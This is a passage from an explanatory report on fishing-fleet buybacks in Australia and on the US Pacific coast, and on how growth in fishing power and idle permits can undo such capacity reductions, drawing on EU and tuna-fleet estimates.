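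Pascoe and colleagues give two reasons for the rise. The boats that left were less efficient on average, and those that stayed had less competition on the fishing grounds. Fishers had feared a fall instead, because prawns are scattered over a huge area and a smaller fleet searches less of it. The estimates partly support this fear. A boat did better in weeks when more boats were out, perhaps because crews shared information, but worse in years when the whole fleet was larger, and the second effect was stronger. Pascoe and colleagues note that the weekly pattern could also arise because the least efficient boats may be the last to stop fishing each season.

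The rise in efficiency undid only a little of the buyback. The number of active boats fell from 89 in 2005 to 51 in 2007. If the buyback made each remaining boat 8 per cent more efficient, the 51 were equivalent to about 55 of the earlier boats, and the cut of 38 boats was equivalent to a cut of about 34. This overstates the leakage, because part of the rise in average efficiency came from losing weak boats and the comparison goes back to the late 1990s, before the buyback. The 8 per cent excludes changes in nets and engines, which the model counts separately.

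Deadweight may have been a bigger problem. Between 2000 and 2005 the fleet shrank from 121 boats to 89, or about six a year. At that rate, about 76 boats would have been left in 2007, so roughly a third of the boats that disappeared between 2005 and 2007 might have gone anyway. But without a buyback the decline might have slowed once the weakest owners had left, in which case the share would be smaller.

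The same model also estimates fishing power, the most that a boat could catch with a given net, engine and supply of prawns. Fishing power was growing by 3 or 4 per cent a year in the mid-1990s. It stopped growing around 2001 and then fell, but was still higher in 2007 than in 1995. The fall may reflect tighter rules, including a shorter season, rather than boats becoming worse at catching prawns, because much of the effect of such rules appears in the model as a change in technology. Pascoe and colleagues combined this decline with the rise in efficiency and found that total productivity had stayed fairly constant.

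Their estimate of crowding is also less reliable than its precision suggests. The fleet shrank almost every year, so the effect of anything else that changed steadily over the period could be mistaken for an effect of having fewer boats. And the data end in 2007, too early to show whether owners later spent their higher profits on catching power, as Weninger and McConnell's model predicts.

Managers had intended to remove that temptation by limiting catches directly from 2008. The fishery joined the national buyback on that condition, according to *Administration of the Buyback Component of the Securing our Fishing Future* (2009), a report by Australia's national auditor, ANAO. The fishers had unanimously agreed to the limits in return for a promise that the government would try to buy a minimum number of boats. ANAO warned that without catch limits the gains could be lost as owners made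 their gear more efficient. The government finished buying the boats in 2006, but by 2010 the planned start of catch quotas had slipped to 2012.

### Securing our Fishing Future, 2005–06

The national package followed years of overfishing. In 2005, government scientists classed 24 of 83 assessed stocks as overfished, still being fished too heavily, or both. The government set aside A$220 million, including A$149 million to buy fishing concessions (licences and other fishing rights). Most of the rest went to businesses and workers who lost out, and some paid for fisheries management.

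Officials divided most of the buyback money among four fisheries.

| Fishery | Share of concessions sought | Budget | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Prawn | 25% | A$57.2 million | Yes |
| Southern and Eastern Scalefish and Shark (includes South East Trawl) | About 50% | A$45.1 million | Yes |
| Eastern Tuna and Billfish | 30% | A$34.3 million | Yes |
| Bass Strait scallops | 80%, later 75% | A$6.0 million | No |

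Officials held a two-round reverse auction in 2006. They received 875 offers and accepted 292, at prices from A$6,000 to A$9.6 million. They spent A$148.7 million on more than 550 concessions, about a third of those available.

A computer program chose which offers to accept. Outside experts had advised officials to judge each offer by how much fishing it would remove for the money, but officials set the program to buy as many concessions as possible. This favours unused rights, because they sell for less. With A$1 million, for example, the program would buy ten idle licences at A$100,000 each rather than four active ones of the same type at A$250,000. The separate targets and budgets stopped it from spending everything in the cheapest fishery, but it still favoured idle rights within each one. For northern prawns, however, officials required at least 19 of the boat rights to be active.

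The scallop fishery was an extreme case. The government had closed it for at least three years from 2006, so every licence was idle. Owners still wanted high prices, because they expected the stock to recover and the smaller fleet to make more money. Successful offers in the first round averaged A$228,000 per package of scallop rights. In the end, the government bought 22 of the 122 packages it wanted.

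ANAO also questioned almost A$14 million of extra spending in the tuna fishery. Officials had already met their target there, but their rules let them keep buying at up to 10 per cent above the highest price paid so far. Nobody checked whether the money would have done more good in another fishery or in the second round.

Sellers gave up their concessions but could keep their boats and stay in the industry. An owner could claim A$25,000 for scrapping a boat. By 2009 the fisheries authority had caught two vessels fishing illegally after the buyback, and it thought its patrols and tracking had deterred others. That count would not include boats that moved lawfully into state or foreign fisheries.

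### What happened to productivity and profits

The government cut catch limits in the tuna, scalefish and scallop fisheries for 2006, and in 2007 adopted a policy of setting catches to rebuild stocks and maximise profit. Both changes make the buyback's effect hard to isolate. Fuel prices and the Australian dollar were also high, which hurt profits and pushed owners to become more efficient or leave.

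Stephan and Vieira found that productivity grew in every fishery they studied.

| Fishery and period | Average growth a year | After adjusting for stock |
|---|---|---|
| Otter trawlers in the former South East Trawl, 1996–97 to 2010–11 | Not given | 10% |
| Eastern Tuna and Billfish, 1995–96 to 2010–11 | 6.7% | No adjustment |
| Gillnet, hook and trap boats, 1998–99 to 2010–11 | About 2% | 0.9% (to 2008–09) |
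| Northern Prawn, tiger season, 1999–2000 to 2009–10 | 7% | 3% |
| Northern Prawn, banana season, 1998–99 to 2009–10 | 15% | No adjustment |

Adjusting for stocks removes more than half of the productivity growth in the tiger prawn season. Scientists had no stock estimates for banana prawns, and Stephan and Vieira think the 15 per cent growth there probably reflects abundant prawns. In the trawl fishery the adjustment raises growth, because stocks were falling. Growth of 10 per cent a year for 14 years would almost quadruple productivity, far more than a buyback could plausibly achieve. The number of trawlers fell by 52 per cent between 2004–05 and 2010–11, and Stephan and Vieira attribute most of the gain in those years to better use of inputs by the remaining operators.

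Productivity mostly grew faster after the buyback, and Stephan and Vieira think the exit of inefficient boats probably contributed. But in the tuna fishery and the gillnet, hook and trap fishery, the faster growth began in 2003–04, before the government announced the package in November 2005. In the Torres Strait prawn fishery, it began in 2000–01, about five years before a voluntary surrender of licences there. Owners in all three fisheries were already leaving, so comparing averages before and after 2006 would overstate the buyback's effect. Stephan and Vieira attribute the smaller tuna fleet mainly to market conditions and partly to the buyback.

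Profits also improved. In 2010 the government's economists reported that boats in the northern prawn, tuna, and scalefish and shark fisheries were taking their catch at lower cost (FiskerForum, *Commonwealth fisheries on up front*, 2010). Pascoe and colleagues add that the improvement in the prawn fishery remained after allowing for fuel costs, prawn prices and an unusually good banana prawn season. The fisheries authority was more cautious about early increases in catch per boat, and thought the increase in the tuna fishery came mainly from boats catching more albacore.

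Quotas limited how much of the main scalefish and shark species the more productive boats could catch. The prawn and tuna fisheries still relied on boat and gear limits in 2009, so better boats there could replace some of the fishing the government had paid to remove. Paul Morris, a senior official at the bureau that studied the profits, said good management could achieve much of what buybacks do.

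### Buyouts in state fisheries

State governments manage most fishing close to shore, and evidence on buyouts there is more limited. In 2004 the federal government bought licences from fishers who had lost access to parts of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. A 2007 consultants' review, summarised by ANAO, concluded that such a buyout could not succeed unless it was coordinated with the rules for the remaining fleet. Where the two were not coordinated, fishers offset the reduction by adding capacity or moving to other fisheries.

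Queensland began a buyback of net-fishing licences in 2016. New South Wales put A$16 million into helping commercial fishers adjust to a new system of shares, partly by buying out businesses. Auditors examined whether officials had run that process fairly, but a probity audit does not measure how much fishing the money removed.

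## A comparison of ports after the Pacific coast buyback

The Australian economists could not compare their fleet with a similar one that had no buyback. The 2003 buyback of groundfish trawlers on the US Pacific coast allows a better comparison, because some ports lost far more fishing capacity than others. The boats bought out had earned 61 per cent of groundfish revenue in Eureka, California, and 15 per cent in San Francisco. Strabo and colleagues used these differences to estimate how much the remaining boats gained.

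### How officials chose the boats

The fishery covers more than 90 species, including rockfish, sole and sablefish. Its trawl fleet tripled between 1976 and 1979, after the United States excluded foreign boats, and many of the fish it caught lived long and reproduced slowly. Managers capped the number of permits in 1994, but overfishing continued, and the government declared the fishery a disaster in 2000. Managers then cut catch limits for ten overfished species almost to zero and recommended closing nearly 52,000 square kilometres of ocean, according to Mongabay's *25 years after disaster declaration, major U.S. fishery makes a comeback* (2026). The fishery has since recovered, but these measures make it hard to tell how much the buyback contributed.

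Congress authorised the buyback in February 2003, owners bid in August, and the successful bidders had to stop fishing by early December. Officials ranked the bids by dividing each asking price by the boat's average yearly revenue from groundfish, Dungeness crab and pink shrimp in its best three years between 1998 and 2001. Those years were over before Congress acted, so owners could not improve their rank by fishing harder.

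The ranking seems to have favoured productive boats. The government bought 91 trawl permits and left 172, according to NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2004), a reduction of about 35 per cent. The boats that sold had earned 40 per cent of all trawlers' revenue in 2002. The gap is modest, but adverse selection would have made their share of revenue smaller than their share of permits.

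The same formula made it impossible to buy idle permits. If a boat had landed nothing in the years that counted, its owner's bid was measured against zero revenue, so no price was low enough to win. Before the auction, one person asked NMFS to set a basic price for permits with no past harvest. NMFS replied in *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2003) that Congress's formula required past revenue. The scheme therefore had little risk of wasting money on unused permits, but it left them all available for later use.

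Sellers surrendered their groundfish permits along with 121 state permits for crab and shrimp. Their boats could never fish again anywhere or be registered in another country. Most owners could keep their boats for other work, but those whose boats were registered only with a state had to scrap them.

The remaining fishers took on a loan of $35.7 million at 6.97 per cent interest. Trawler owners owed $28.4 million of it, and crab and shrimp fishers owed the rest. The trawler owners repaid their share through a fee of 5 per cent of the value of their groundfish landings. Fishers approved the fees with more than 85 per cent of the weighted vote. Trawler owners had a good reason to agree, because managers planned to divide the fishery into individual quotas and give the retired boats' share to those who stayed.

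### Comparing one port with another

Suppose one port loses 10 per cent of its capacity and another loses 40 per cent. After the buyback, the remaining boats earn 10 per cent more in the first port and 50 per cent more in the second. A general rise in fish prices would help boats in both ports, so it can't explain the difference. Revenue per boat grows about 36 per cent more in the second port than in the first (1.5 divided by 1.1). The second port also loses 30 percentage points more capacity, so each extra point removed raises the remaining boats' revenue by a little over 1 per cent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

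Strabo and colleagues measured each port's loss as the share of its 1998–2001 groundfish revenue earned by boats the government later bought. They followed the boats that stayed from 1994 to 2010, the last year before individual quotas. They compared each boat with its own past so that differences in skippers' skill would not distort the result.

Their main sample is 70 trawlers that fished for groundfish in every one of those 17 years. They left out ports that had lost no capacity, mostly in southern California, because the fish, rules and markets there were different. To estimate what boats gained compared with no buyback, they therefore assume that the pattern among the affected ports also holds for a port that lost no capacity. This extrapolation is fairly small, because two of the ports they kept had lost only about 1 per cent of their capacity.

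### What the remaining boats gained

| Boats that stayed | Number | Change in yearly revenue per percentage point removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trawlers active every year | 70 | +1.4% |
| All trawlers | 146 | +0.5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Fixed-gear boats active every year | 24 | −0.2%, not distinguishable from zero |
| All fixed-gear boats | 113 | +0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |

The active trawlers' ports had lost an average of 27.7 per cent of their capacity. A revenue gain of 1.4 per cent for each percentage point lost compounds to about 47 per cent, though the margin of error runs from about 12 to 94 per cent. The gain appeared soon after the buyback and lasted until 2010.

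Fixed-gear boats catch groundfish with pots or longlines, mostly on different grounds from the trawlers. If hard-hit ports had been recovering from a local slump, these boats might have gained too. They did not, which is some evidence that the trawlers gained because other trawlers had left, but a sample of 24 boats makes this a weak test.

Strabo and colleagues conclude that only active boats benefited, but the result for all trawlers is too imprecise to show this. Its margin of error runs from about −0.5 to 1.5 per cent a point, so trawlers as a whole may have gained nothing or nearly as much as the active ones. Active boats may also have taken some of their extra catch from part-time boats in the same port, so some of the estimated benefit may have been a transfer within the fleet.

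The size of the estimated gain also suggests that it may be too high. If the remaining boats in a port that lost 27.7 per cent of its capacity had taken over all the retired boats' groundfish revenue, their own groundfish revenue would have risen by about 38 per cent. The estimated rise for the active trawlers is 94 per cent. Part of the difference arises because small operations grew fastest in percentage terms. For each percentage point of capacity their port lost, boats in the lowest quarter by past revenue gained 3.6 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for those in the highest quarter.

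Strabo and colleagues estimate that the active trawlers earned an extra $67.7 million in revenue over seven years. A 2004 survey found that running costs, such as fuel and crew, took about 55 per cent of revenue, which would leave about $30.5 million. The trawlers paid $6.5 million in fees on their landings, so they gained $4.66 before fees for every dollar of fees, and $23.9 million in total after fees. In the ports that lost the most capacity, the average boat came out about $596,000 ahead. In ports that lost less than a tenth of their capacity, the average boat ended up about $10,000 worse off, because it paid the same fee rate for almost no benefit.

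The figure of $4.66 overstates the scheme's gain, because owners paid no fees for most of the first two years and later paid too little to clear the loan on time. Charging fees from the start would have lowered it to $3.42. Measured against the fixed yearly payment needed to clear the whole loan in 30 years, the gain was $1.52 per dollar. This is the best guide to whether the buyback paid for itself. It is a low estimate in one way, because it charges the entire loan to 70 boats that made up only about half the trawl fleet. But it also leaves out any money the owners spent on engines, gear and maintenance.

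### How firm the estimate is

Difference-in-differences assumes that revenue would have followed the same path in every port without the buyback. But before 2003, active trawlers' revenue had been falling relative to other ports in those that later lost the most capacity, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Strabo and colleagues point out that if this decline would have continued without the buyback, the buyback did more good than their main estimate implies. Allowing for the decline gives a gain of between 1.0 and 3.1 per cent a point. But if those ports had just had a few bad years, revenue might have recovered anyway, and the main estimate would be too high.

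The method also assumes that nobody changed how they fished because they expected the buyback. When Strabo and colleagues included 2003 in the years used to measure each port's loss, the effect shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They suggest that owners who were about to sell had already changed how much they fished that year, so 2003 is a poor guide to normal capacity. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the assumption probably doesn't hold for some owners.

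The 70 trawlers worked from about 15 ports, and boats in the same port share buyers, weather and nearby fish. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each boat were independent. About six of the trawlers came from ports that had lost less than 10 per cent of their capacity, five of them from Half Moon Bay. Compared with those boats, revenue rose by 45 per cent in ports that lost 10–20 per cent of capacity, 27 per cent in ports that lost 20–40 per cent, and 137 per cent in ports that lost more. The gain was smallest in the middle group, whereas a simple account of the buyback would predict that it rises steadily with the capacity lost.

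A separate test on Dungeness crab supports the main result. Sellers also gave up their crab permits, so the buyback shrank the crab fleet too, but the cuts were spread differently across ports. Crab boats' total revenue rose by 0.9 per cent for each point of crab capacity removed. An unrelated local event is less likely to have matched both patterns. Boats moving to quieter ports would have blurred the comparison, but only 11 of the 70 trawlers changed their main port.

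### Why lasting revenue can hide leakage

The lasting revenue gains don't show that the scheme prevented capacity creep, although Strabo and colleagues conclude that they do. In the earlier example of a race for fish, the remaining owners' revenue doubled permanently, but they spent almost all of the gain competing with one another. A study that measured only their revenue would have found a large and lasting gain.

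To detect this kind of leakage, researchers need to know what owners spent. Strabo and colleagues had no records of spending on boats and gear, and assumed that running costs stayed at 55 per cent of revenue. Their estimate of the net benefit would therefore have been the same even if owners had bought bigger nets or burned more fuel to catch each fish.

In a port with the average loss, an active trawler's groundfish catch more than doubled compared with what it would otherwise have been, without a clear rise in the number of trips. Boats brought back more fish per trip, with a larger share of cheap species. Less crowded fishing grounds or better gear could explain this. Boats that had been fishing furthest below their potential gained the most, which suggests that some of the increase came from latent capacity in boats that were already active.

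These larger catches did not necessarily harm the fish, because catch limits applied to the whole fleet and the owners could land the retired boats' share without exceeding the limits.

### Quota value and the cost of the loan

Holland and colleagues had better information on costs, but only from 2009 onwards. When managers introduced the planned quotas in 2011, they gave those who had stayed the share that would have gone to the retired boats. That share was around 40 per cent of the quota for the main species other than Pacific whiting, and less than 6 per cent for whiting. Holland and colleagues estimated what this extra quota earned each year and compared it with the cost of the trawl fleet's part of the loan.

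They counted the extra quota only where the fleet needed it. Boats used 31 per cent of their Dover sole quota, for example, so extra quota did not help them catch more. But the boats did need some of the retired boats' quota for sablefish, petrale sole and, in most years, whiting.

| Yearly average, 2011–14 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Earnings from the extra quota after running costs | 5.25 |
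| Market value of the extra quota | 4.08 |
| Earnings from the extra quota after running and fixed costs | 2.37 |
| Payment needed to clear the loan, from 2004 | 2.28 |
| Payment needed to clear the loan, from 2011 | 2.88 |
| Fees the boats actually paid | 3.31 |

The required payment had risen because the early fees covered only the interest, and by 2011 the fleet owed $32.5 million. If owners could catch the extra fish without spending more on boats and gear, the quota easily covered the loan. If their fixed costs rose in proportion to the catch, the quota did not quite cover the payment required from 2011. Holland and colleagues think the actual outcome was between these two cases, which would mean the buyback probably paid for itself. But whiting boats did badly, because they paid more than half the fees and received little of the benefit.

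The figures for 2009 and 2010 are more useful for judging the buyback alone, since managers had not yet introduced quotas. Applying the same shares to those years gives earnings of about $4.6 million a year after running costs, close to what Strabo and colleagues estimate by a different method. After fixed costs, only about $1.3 million was left, well short of the loan payment. So within six years of the buyback, the cost of keeping and equipping boats absorbed most of the gain. Some of this may have been leakage, but without figures from before 2003, nobody can tell how much fixed costs had grown.

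The fleet was also still larger than it needed to be. The number of active boats outside the whiting fishery fell 30 per cent, from 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014, and average profit per boat more than doubled to $58,400. Holland and colleagues can't say how much of that improvement the quotas caused.

### Idle permits and crab pots

In telephone interviews in late 2007 and early 2008, people who knew the buyback well said that owners had started using idle permits again, a form of leakage that a comparison of ports could miss. A fisheries economist thought the trawl fleet could shrink by another 30 per cent and still catch its quota, and almost exactly that happened after 2009. One interviewee nevertheless thought the buyback had reduced catching power below what it would otherwise have been, because the ranking had removed the most productive boats.

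Strabo and colleagues checked whether trawlers with permits were more likely to fish for groundfish after the buyback if their port had lost more capacity, and found no sign that they were. This is evidence against idle boats returning to fishing in large numbers in the ports that lost the most capacity. But the comparison would not have shown a return that was similar in size all along the coast. The sample also excludes any boat that first acquired a permit after 2003.

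People in Astoria and Newport, Oregon, told a researcher in 2006 that sellers had used their payments to buy inactive permits, new boats and gear, including crab pots. They also described a large supply of second-hand equipment, because owners had stripped the boats that could no longer fish. Cheap gear would have made it easier for other owners to upgrade. These reports show that money moved into other fisheries but not how much, since they cover only two towns and don't count the pots or permits.

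Fishers had predicted much of this before the auction. One asked NMFS to stop sellers from spending the money on crab and shrimp permits and gear, and another wanted it to bar them for life from fishing. The agency replied that it had no legal authority to do either. One commenter estimated that Oregon alone had at least 100 unused crab permits. Oregon would also hold a lottery to issue more shrimp permits if the number of active ones fell below 150, so the lottery would have partly undone a large enough buyback.

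### Which features could have limited leakage

The ban on fishing with the retired boats almost certainly prevented some spillover, since owners could not send them to Alaska or sell them to a foreign fleet. But Strabo and colleagues can't measure how much, because the ban applied to every boat the government bought. Their comparison can estimate the effect of losing capacity but not the effect of any other feature of the scheme, because ports differed only in how much capacity they lost.

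Strabo and colleagues give much of the credit to the control date, which removed the incentive to invest for a bigger quota. Managers honoured that date when they introduced quotas eight years later, basing most of them on catches from 1994 to 2003. But an owner who bought a bigger net in 2004 could still have used it to catch more fish until 2011. The prospect of quotas gave him fewer years to recover the cost, which probably discouraged some upgrades.

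Trip limits, which capped how much of certain species a boat could land, may have mattered as much. Under them, a more powerful boat could not simply take a larger share of the most valuable fish. Managers had used trip limits since before the buyback, and changes to them affected the whole coast, so comparing ports can't separate their effect either.

The crab result is another reason to be cautious about the control date's role. Managers did not use quotas or trip limits for Dungeness crab, and the groundfish control date did not protect crab fishers from one another. Crab boats in ports that lost more capacity still earned more, on average, over the seven years, so higher revenue evidently did not depend on the control date. Determining whether higher profits did would require records of what groundfish and crab owners spent on their boats before and after 2003.

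The loan should have discouraged people from investing in the hope of another buyback, as in Munro and Sumaila's example, but the debt has since become less of a burden. Under a 2020 law the government cut the amount owed by $5.9 million, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. The fee on groundfish fell from 3.5 to 2.25 per cent in 2025, after NMFS calculated in *Fishing Capacity Reduction Program for the Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2024) that the old rate would collect more than it needed. Fishers who remember the 2020 cut may doubt that they would have to repay all of a future loan.

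## Measurements of growing fishing power

Strabo and colleagues had no records of what the remaining owners spent, so their comparison of Pacific ports could not detect whether those owners had bought better gear. Another way to look for capacity creep is to measure fishing power, which is a vessel's daily catch from a given stock compared with that of a reference vessel. Most of these measurements come from scientists who need them to correct their estimates of fish stocks. The measurements show that boats in most fleets keep getting better at catching fish, but they are much weaker evidence on whether buybacks make boats improve faster.

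### Separating better boats from more fish

Fisheries scientists usually assume that catch equals fishing effort times fish density times catchability. Effort can be days at sea or hooks in the water, and catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. A boat's catch per day can therefore rise because the boat has improved or because there are more fish.

Two boats working the same ground in the same week face the same density of fish, so if one lands 12 tonnes a day and the other 10, the first has 1.2 times the fishing power. Comparing different years is harder because density can change. Suppose a boat's daily catch rises from 10 to 12 tonnes over ten years while the density of fish falls by a fifth. Its fishing power has risen by 50 per cent (1.2 divided by 0.8), or 4.1 per cent a year. A scientist who wrongly assumed that density was constant would put the rise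 at only 20 per cent, or 1.8 per cent a year.

This mistake is easy to make, because scientists often have to infer density from catch rates. Norwegian lobster fishers began using traps with two chambers in the 1980s, and their catch rates seemed fairly stable for decades. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* (2022) found that catch rates had in fact fallen substantially once they were corrected for the better traps, using experimental fishing and fishers' knowledge of old gear. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, describes a similar problem with Indian Ocean bigeye tuna. Scientists estimated the stock at 27 per cent of its unfished level assuming longline boats had not improved, but at 17 per cent assuming they had improved by 1 per cent a year.

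Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing boats that have a device with boats that don't. In Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, Robins and colleagues (1997) found that a GPS receiver raised a trawler's fishing power by 4 per cent. Adding a plotter, which draws the boat's position on a chart, raised the total gain to 7 per cent in the first year and 12 per cent by the third, as skippers learned to use it. But this method needs good records of who installed what, and it stops working once every boat has the device.

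If those records don't exist, researchers can measure how much more new boats catch than the boats they replace. This method misses anything owners add to their existing boats. Comparing commercial catch rates with a scientific survey should capture every kind of improvement, but Hoyle notes that both the catch rates and the survey results vary a lot from year to year, and most tuna fisheries have no such survey.

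### The auditors' sum

In 2008 the European Commission estimated that technology was making fishing vessels about 3 per cent better at catching fish each year. The European Court of Auditors applied this rate to the fleet of the twelve countries that made up the EU in 1992. Over 16 years, growth of 3 per cent a year raises catching ability to 160 per cent of its starting level. The fleet's official capacity, in tonnage and engine power, fell by 29 per cent over the same period. By this estimate, the smaller fleet of 2008 could catch about 14 per cent more than the fleet of 1992 (1.60 × 0.71 ≈ 1.14).

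Whether the fleet's catching ability rose or fell depends heavily on how fast technology improved. At about 2.2 per cent a year, better technology would have cancelled the fall in official capacity. At 1.4 per cent, the fleet would have lost 11 per cent of its catching ability, and at 4 per cent it would have gained 33 per cent. In early 2009 the Commission reported that official capacity was falling by 2 to 3 per cent a year and warned that technology might cancel the reduction, according to FishSec's *Slow progress in national reporting on balance in fisheries Commission says* (2009). In a European Parliament summary of the Commission's conclusions, technological progress is about as large as the reductions.

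The auditors also assumed that older boats leave first. If those boats caught a fifth less for their size than the average boat, the 29 per cent cut in official capacity would have removed only about 23 per cent of the fleet's catching ability. The 2008 fleet could then have caught about 23 per cent more than the 1992 fleet, rather than 14 per cent more.

Another possible error would make 14 per cent too high. The official figures already count the bigger hulls and engines that help some boats catch more. If the Commission's 3 per cent also includes gains from these, the auditors counted them twice.

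The EU fleet's actual catch fell from over 7 million tonnes in 1995 to 5 million in 2009, which the Commission blamed largely on overfishing. The fall doesn't contradict the auditors, because they were estimating what the fleet could catch from a given stock, and many stocks had shrunk.

### Estimates by fleet and gear

The best-known review of the evidence, by Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly (2019), collected 51 estimates of growth in fishing power. Most were between 2 and 4 per cent a year, rates at which a fleet's fishing power doubles every 18 to 35 years even if the number of boats stays the same.

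Palomares and Pauly also found that longer studies gave lower rates. They fitted the formula 13.8 × Y^−0.511 for the yearly rate in per cent, where Y is the length of the study in years. It gives 4.3 per cent for a 10-year study, 3.3 per cent for 16 years and 1.3 per cent for a century. The Commission's 3 per cent is about what the formula gives for the auditors' 16-year period.

The formula describes how published estimates vary, which may not be how boats improve. Palomares and Pauly suggest that researchers often publish short studies because an effective new device has just come into use, so those studies overstate normal progress. But Hoyle points out that long studies tend to miss upgrades to existing boats and the knowledge that crews build up, so their rates are probably too low. The true long-run rate could easily be between the short-study and long-study estimates.

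Newer estimates vary widely between fleets. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* (Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) estimated that catch rates, after allowing for changes in the amount of fish, grew by an average of 3.5 per cent a year worldwide, but only 1.4 per cent in industrial fleets. The table adds estimates that Hoyle collected for tuna boats, including purse seiners, which surround a school of fish with a net.

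| Fleet | Yearly growth in fishing power |
|---|---|
| Japanese longliners in the western Pacific, 1976–2010, from replacing boats only | 0.65–2.2% |
| Industrial fleets worldwide, 1950–2017 | 1.4% |
| Purse seiners from four fleets in the western and central Pacific, 1993–2010 | 3.8% |
| Purse seiners in the waters of a group of Pacific island states, 2006–18 | 3–6% |
| Small-scale fleets worldwide, 1950–2017 | 5% |

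Purse seiners probably improve faster than longliners because so much of their work is finding fish, and search technology has advanced quickly. They now use floating devices that attract tuna and report by satellite how much fish is underneath. On French boats, the echo sounders in these devices raised the catch from each set of the net by about 10 per cent and cut the time spent searching.

But part of the gap between the two kinds of boat comes from how scientists measure them. Scientists usually count longline effort in hooks, so a crew that sets more hooks a day does not appear to have more fishing power, although its daily catch rises. The longline figures in the table also leave out upgrades to existing boats.

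At the industrial average growth rate of 1.4 per cent a year, the EU fleet of 2008 would have had less catching ability than the fleet of 1992. The auditors could still be right, because a worldwide average over 67 years may not fit European boats in those 16 years. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* (Galbraith and colleagues, 2017) tested growth rates of 2, 5 and 8 per cent in a model of world fishing, and 5 per cent best matched the growth in catches over the twentieth century. That rate includes the gain from replacing whole fishing methods with better ones, so it is too high for a fleet that keeps the same method.

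### Power that the official figures missed

European rules allowed governments to subsidise improvements to fishing boats, provided the improvements did not increase a boat's ability to catch fish. The countries the European Court of Auditors visited all checked that tonnage and engine power had not gone up, but did not adequately check the boats' ability to catch fish. In one British project, an owner used the aid to replace an ordinary propeller with one inside a nozzle, a ring that helps it push the boat. The boat's official capacity did not change, but it became faster, and its skipper told the auditors that he was catching more fish.

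It is hard to know how common this was. Applicants in Portugal and Denmark often predicted larger catches when they asked for money. The auditors found no evidence of larger catches in the Danish projects they examined, and Portuguese officials said the predictions were theoretical, made because owners had to show that their investment would be profitable.

The official engine figures can also be wrong. A study for the European Commission tested engines on 68 vessels in 14 countries, and in 51 per cent of the tests the engine was more powerful than its certificate stated. Agence Europe's *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels* reports indirect signs of the same problem on a further 16 per cent of the vessels. These figures can't be applied to the whole EU fleet, because specialist inspectors chose the vessels and may have chosen suspicious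 ones. Afloat, an Irish boating magazine, reported in 2019 that only about six countries regularly rechecked a sample of engines.

Oceana (2025) examined 50 trawlers and purse seiners in the Spanish Mediterranean and concluded that 94 per cent appeared to have more powerful engines than their certificates showed. Their certified power totalled 14,393 horsepower, but Oceana estimated their real power at 32,980, according to Oceanographic's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*. Oceana is a campaign group and was looking for fraud, so this sample too may be worse than the fleet as a whole.

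If the relationship that Pascoe and colleagues estimated for Australian prawn boats also held in Spain, an engine with more than twice its certified power would raise a boat's catch by only about a quarter. False certificates also don't necessarily distort the size of a buyback. If every engine has always had twice its certified power, scrapping a fifth of the certified power removes a fifth of the real power too. The official figures become misleading if owners understate engine power more over time, or if the boats that stay have more hidden power than the boats that leave.

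The European Court of Auditors' *EU fisheries controls* (2017) still found weaknesses in how countries checked their fleets' capacity. From January 2028, some high-risk vessels will have to carry equipment that monitors engine power continuously, according to EU Reporter. This should detect oversized engines but not nozzles, better nets or fish-finding software. The Commission told the auditors that measuring fishing gear might give a better idea of what a boat can catch, but would need much more data and be harder to enforce. Northern Prawn managers switched to counting net length, but owners still found ways to catch more with each metre of net.

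Bastardie, Wakeford and colleagues (2026), in *How to ensure sustainable fisheries while renewing the EU fishing fleet*, found that every EU country's fleet was below its official capacity ceiling. Yet in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, 88 per cent of the active boats they could assess belonged to fleets that relied too heavily on overfished stocks in 2022, though most of those boats were in fleets where the balance between boats and fish was improving. Tonnage and engine power, which the ceilings limit, are therefore a poor guide to overfishing. The figures don't prove that better technology caused the imbalance, since a fleet can also have too many boats to begin with.

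### How quickly a fleet regains its old capacity

A simple formula combines a buyback, the return of idle boats and growth in fishing power. Suppose a buyback removes a share *r* of a fleet's capacity, and other boats soon replace a share *L* of what it removed. Each boat's fishing power then grows at a yearly rate *g*. After *t* years, the fleet's capacity as a share of its starting level is:

(1 − r(1 − L)) × (1 + g)^t

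If the buyback removes 20 per cent of the fleet's capacity and other boats replace none of it, growth in fishing power of 3 per cent a year will bring the fleet back to its old capacity in about seven and a half years. The table gives the time for other values.

| Share of the cut that other boats replace | Growth of 1.4% a year | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 years | 7.5 years | 4.6 years |
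| 15% | 13.4 years | 6.3 years | 3.8 years |
| Two-thirds | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

The 15 per cent and two-thirds are GAO's figures for active and potential capacity in New England. The bottom row therefore applies only if newly active boats almost immediately fish as hard as the boats they replace.

Managers can use these times to estimate when they would need another cut to keep capacity below its old level. The times don't measure leakage, because capacity would have grown without the buyback too. At 3 per cent a year, it would have reached 125 per cent of its old level after seven and a half years. With the buyback it is back at 100 per cent by then, which is still a fifth lower than it would have been.

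By the auditors' figures, too, the 29 per cent fall in official capacity had a large effect, though buybacks caused only part of it. Without that fall, 16 years of growth at 3 per cent a year would have taken the fleet to 160 per cent of its 1992 catching ability, not 114 per cent.

Growth in fishing power counts as leakage only if the buyback speeds it up. Suppose a buyback removes 20 per cent of capacity, idle boats replace none of it, and growth in fishing power rises from 3 to 4 per cent a year as a result. After ten years the fleet's capacity would be only 12 per cent smaller than it would have been without the buyback, so the faster growth would have undone about two-fifths of the cut. Undoing all of it would take about 23 years. One extra percentage point of growth matters, but many published estimates differ from one another by more than that.

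### Whether buybacks make boats improve faster

The usual estimates of fishing power can't show whether it grows faster after a buyback. The auditors used the same 3 per cent for every year, whether governments were scrapping many boats or few. The averages by fleet and gear don't separate fleets that had buybacks from those that did not.

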